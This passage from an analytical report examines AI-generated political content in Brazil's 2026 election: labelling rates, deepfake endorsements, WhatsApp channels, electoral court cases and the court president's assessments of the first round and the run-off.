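But campaigns may have had other reasons to avoid deepfakes. They use much of their AI for jingles, animations and flattering pictures, which do not require deepfakes. Some campaigns may also have left the riskier material to their supporters. A fake posted on a volunteer's account can help a candidate just as much, and the court can fine the candidate only with proof of prior knowledge. VigIA's figures do not distinguish supporters acting alone from those acting for a campaign.

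The official accounts had a better record, but one in three of their AI posts still lacked a label. Labelling is the simplest duty in the resolution and takes almost no effort. Correio do Brasil's *IA é usada sem identificação em contas oficiais de candidatos* (2026) reported unlabelled AI on candidates' accounts from the first days of the campaign.

It is harder to say how many of the 474 unlabelled posts from other accounts were unlawful, because the labelling duty applies to campaign advertising. A voter who posts an AI cartoon of a candidate for friends is in a different position from an account that publishes twenty such clips a day for one party, but the percentage of unlabelled posts includes both kinds of post.

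### Promotion, attacks and jokes

VigIA classified 414 of the 920 AI posts (45%) as promoting a candidate, the most common purpose. About a quarter attacked candidates or other people, and a similar share was humour or satire. These categories don't measure deception, because a promotional video can mislead voters with an invented endorsement and an attack can be an obvious caricature.

Invented endorsements were among the most frequent deepfakes, along with fake journalists reading false news. *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), from the Mexican fact-checking organisation Verificado, describes deepfakes that simulated support for a candidate as the most frequent use of AI in the campaign, with millions of views. The court had upheld a fine for this kind of video in May, in the Fortaleza case, but the practice evidently continued.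 Fear of a fine might stop a campaign, but a candidate's fans probably had never heard of the ruling.

Views are also a poor measure of influence, because the same person may watch a clip several times and some viewers will have recognised it as fake or laughed at it. Still, a celebrity endorsement reaches many people who do not follow politics, and they are probably the voters least likely to check whether it is real.

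Lula appeared in 379 of the posts, twice as many as Flávio Bolsonaro with 190. The content about the two men was also different:

- Of the posts showing Lula, 39% were humour or satire and 34% attacked his candidacy.
- Of those showing Flávio, 40% promoted his candidacy and 28% were humour or satire.

Lula was therefore the main target of hostile AI content, which is not surprising for a sitting president. This may mean that Flávio's supporters used AI more, and a separate study points the same way. *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) reports that the Observatório IA nas Eleições, a monitoring project by Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, found that Flávio and his party, the PL, led the improper use of AI before the campaign. Aláfia Lab was not a neutral observer of the court's AI rules, but VigIA's findings, based on a different method and period,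 were compatible with the project's.

Satire was much more common in the Observatório's study, which classified 250 of 413 AI posts, about 60%, as satire meant to ridicule a politician. This is probably because the study covered 1 January to 16 August, when candidates could not yet advertise, so there was less promotional material to count. The two groups may also have distinguished jokes from attacks differently. Neither group's classification of a post as satire would bind a judge.

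### Labels before and during the campaign

More AI posts carried labels as the year went on, at least in these counts.

| Study | Period | AI posts | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatório | 1 January to 16 August | 413 | Nearly two in three |
| VigIA | 16 August to 28 September | 920 | 60% |
| VigIA | 16 August to 24 October | 1,423 | 54% |

The last two rows both come from VigIA, which added 503 posts to its total after the September figures. The overall share without a label fell from 60% to 54%, so only about 44% of the added posts must have lacked one, a clear improvement on the 60% in the earlier group.

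Campaigns may have learned from the court's orders, or platforms may have become better at attaching labels themselves. But the added posts could also come more from official accounts and less from anonymous ones, which would raise the share of labelled posts even if nobody changed their behaviour. Some of the added posts may also date from before 28 September because of the backlog.

Voters may not have noticed every label counted in the data. A small mark in the corner of a video counts as identification, but someone who watches for only a few seconds can easily miss it.

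These totals are least informative about the restricted period. The detailed September figures end three days before it began, and the 24 October total combines the first-round weekend and the start of the run-off period with two months of ordinary campaigning. A researcher would need the time of each post to test whether the ban worked. If it did, new AI posts showing candidates should have dropped sharply on the Thursday before each vote, while posts with genuine footage continued as before.

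### WhatsApp channels and smaller services

The court had trouble with messaging apps for the reason its critics had predicted. On 22 October, Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) named deepfakes and campaigns' use of WhatsApp channels as challenges for the court.

A channel works like a broadcast, with one account publishing messages that any number of followers can read and forward. The exemption for private messages therefore does not protect a campaign that posts a deepfake there. But once followers forward the clip to family groups, neither the court nor researchers can see how far it spreads.

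Researchers also lack access to the private conversations in which WhatsApp users exchange most of their messages. Correio do Brasil reported the use of AI in 282 of 314 suspicious items collected from social networks and messaging apps between 16 and 26 August. Such a collection can include public channels, open groups and messages that users hand over, but not those private conversations. A low count from WhatsApp would therefore not show that little AI content circulated there.

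Even less information is available about smaller services, most of which were not big enough to need a compliance plan and so will not have to submit a final report in December. If a campaign moved its AI material to a small video site and shared only the links, the large platforms' statistics would improve even though the material was still circulating.

### A record number of cases

The TSE had received 804 actions by 22 October, the most it had ever recorded. Meio News reports that disputes between the Lula and Bolsonaro campaigns dominated the docket. The figure covers actions of every kind, not only those about AI, and excludes cases that were still in the regional courts.

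Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports a separate count of decisions on deepfakes alone. The elections and technology observatory at IDP, a Brazilian university, and the legal database company Jusbrasil found 403 such decisions since 2020. An increase of 356% means more than four and a half times as many decisions, but its size depends partly on the period used for comparison. Any election year will have more decisions than a year without elections, and lawyers now use the word "deepfake" for material they would have called a montage in 2020.

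The number of decisions on deepfakes does not show how often complainants won, because it includes both rejected complaints about harmless caricatures and orders to remove forged confessions. One video can also account for several decisions, such as an interim order, a vote by the full bench and a ruling on appeal.

Jornal de Brasília reported that the court's ruling on deepfakes could have affected more than 50 cases pending on 1 September. By the end of that month, VigIA had found only 29 deepfakes on campaign accounts. Some of the cases concerned earlier material or posts by other people, but the gap still suggests that neither number should be treated as the total amount of illegal AI content.

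More removals would not necessarily mean better protection. If judges ordered 200 posts removed in September and 500 in October, they might have worked faster, or campaigns might have broken the rules more often. The speed of removal matters more than the total. The video of Lula's football match had been online for two months when the full bench confirmed its removal, and most of its eventual viewers had probably seen it by then. Time online still doesn't show how many people saw a fake, since one removed after an hour may have reached thousands of phones and one left up for a week may have reached almost nobody.

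A useful measure would combine how long each post stayed online with how many views it received before removal, and would include posts that judges or platforms wrongly took down. The companies may provide some of this information in their final reports to the TSE, due on 19 December, but the ordinance does not require them to report views before removal.

Even complete figures would not establish what effect the rules had, because there is no equivalent election without them for comparison. The 2024 vote is a weak substitute because it was municipal, AI tools were less capable and the AI rules already existed. An election in a neighbouring country would involve different parties, media and courts. The best available comparisons are within the campaign, such as between official and anonymous accounts, or between the hours before and after the restricted period began.

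### The court's verdict on the first round

On the evening of 4 October, Nunes Marques said that the plan with the platforms had worked and that there was no sign of foreign interference (Maia, 2026, *Nunes Marques diz que El Niño e abstenção são principais preocupações*). His main concerns for the run-off were the weather and voters staying at home, rather than AI.

This was early to judge the platforms. The restricted period had most of a day left by either way of counting the hours. The companies had not submitted final figures, and a false video about the results could still have spread overnight. He could know whether the platforms had answered the court's messages that weekend, but not how much AI content they had missed.

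*Nunes Marques diz que eleição só termina quando vontade da população é respeitada* (Abrão, 2026) reports that the independent evidence Nunes Marques cited came from Brazilian and international observers, who had found no serious incidents with the voting machines, voter identification or transport. Those findings are reassuring about the vote itself but do not cover what people saw on their phones.

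He said that none of the court's departments had raised an alert about foreign interference. Earlier that day, the Federal Police had opened a preliminary inquiry into suspected foreign interference and financing, at the request of the Attorney General's Office. The inquiry did not contradict his statement because it had only just begun, but the lack of alerts on election night could not settle whether interference had occurred.

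The publication of results also stopped for about 40 minutes that evening because the system that distributes the data was congested. Nunes Marques said that the court had "absolute control of the situation". A pause like this does not affect the votes, but people can cite it to support fraud theories, and a fabricated clip is much more persuasive when viewers can see that the results have stopped updating.

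On 4 September Correio Braziliense described the judiciary's contingency plan against AI. Providers also had to have manual backups for their automatic restrictions. Nunes Marques said the plan with the platforms had worked, which is encouraging, but he was responsible for that plan. The providers' December reports will be better evidence of whether the automatic restrictions were triggered on time.

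### The run-off and the extended vote

On 24 October, the eve of the run-off, Nunes Marques used a national radio and television address to ask voters to be vigilant and critical about the news they received (Estado de Minas, *Nunes Marques pede vigilância e senso crítico com notícias no 2º turno*, 2026). The advice was sensible, and the broadcast reached WhatsApp users who would never read a court's website. It also put some of the burden of spotting fakes on voters, who often cannot tell a good one from a real recording.

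The largest dispute of the following day arose from a genuine court order by Cristiano Zanin, a justice of the Supreme Federal Court, extending voting hours. Nunes Marques acknowledged that difficulties followed, but said that staff had got round the technical problems without affecting the result (Beija, 2026, *Nunes Marques garante que apuração não foi comprometida após decisão de Zanin*). Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede. He criticised the extension and said he would seek to have the run-off annulled (Capoccia, 2026, *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*).

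By delaying the close, the extension should also have moved the end of the AI rules' restricted period beyond 5 p.m. on Monday 26 October. A platform that had programmed its systems for 5 p.m. would have had to change them at short notice.

Judges of the two courts had already issued conflicting decisions just before the first round, as Abrão noted, and Nunes Marques had declined to comment on the Supreme Federal Court's interventions. After the run-off, he faced distrust that deepfake rules could not remove, because labels and removals can address a fabricated video of a judge but do little to settle arguments over what a real judge decided. *A estratégia de Nunes Marques para evitar teorias da conspiração na apuração* (Borges, 2026) describes Nunes Marques's efforts to prevent conspiracy theories about the count while both courts were under criticism.

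AI still played a part. Capoccia, who writes for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, describes false claims about the reliability of the vote and avatars of invented political analysts. The court's rules do not clearly cover such avatars. An invented analyst is neither a candidate nor a public figure, so the restricted-period ban does not apply. The deepfake ban does cover fictitious people, but a video alleging fraud after the polls close may not count as electoral advertising. A judge would then have to rely on the older rules against false claims about the electoral process, and would need to find the claim false before ordering the video's removal.

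Capoccia was also less favourable to the platforms than Nunes Marques was on 4 October, describing flaws and technical errors on social networks that harmed the campaigns. A faulty filter or broken advertising tool can damage a candidate, who may have only days to get it corrected. The court's rules for the restricted period increased this risk slightly, because they encouraged companies to block content automatically when an error would hurt campaigns most.
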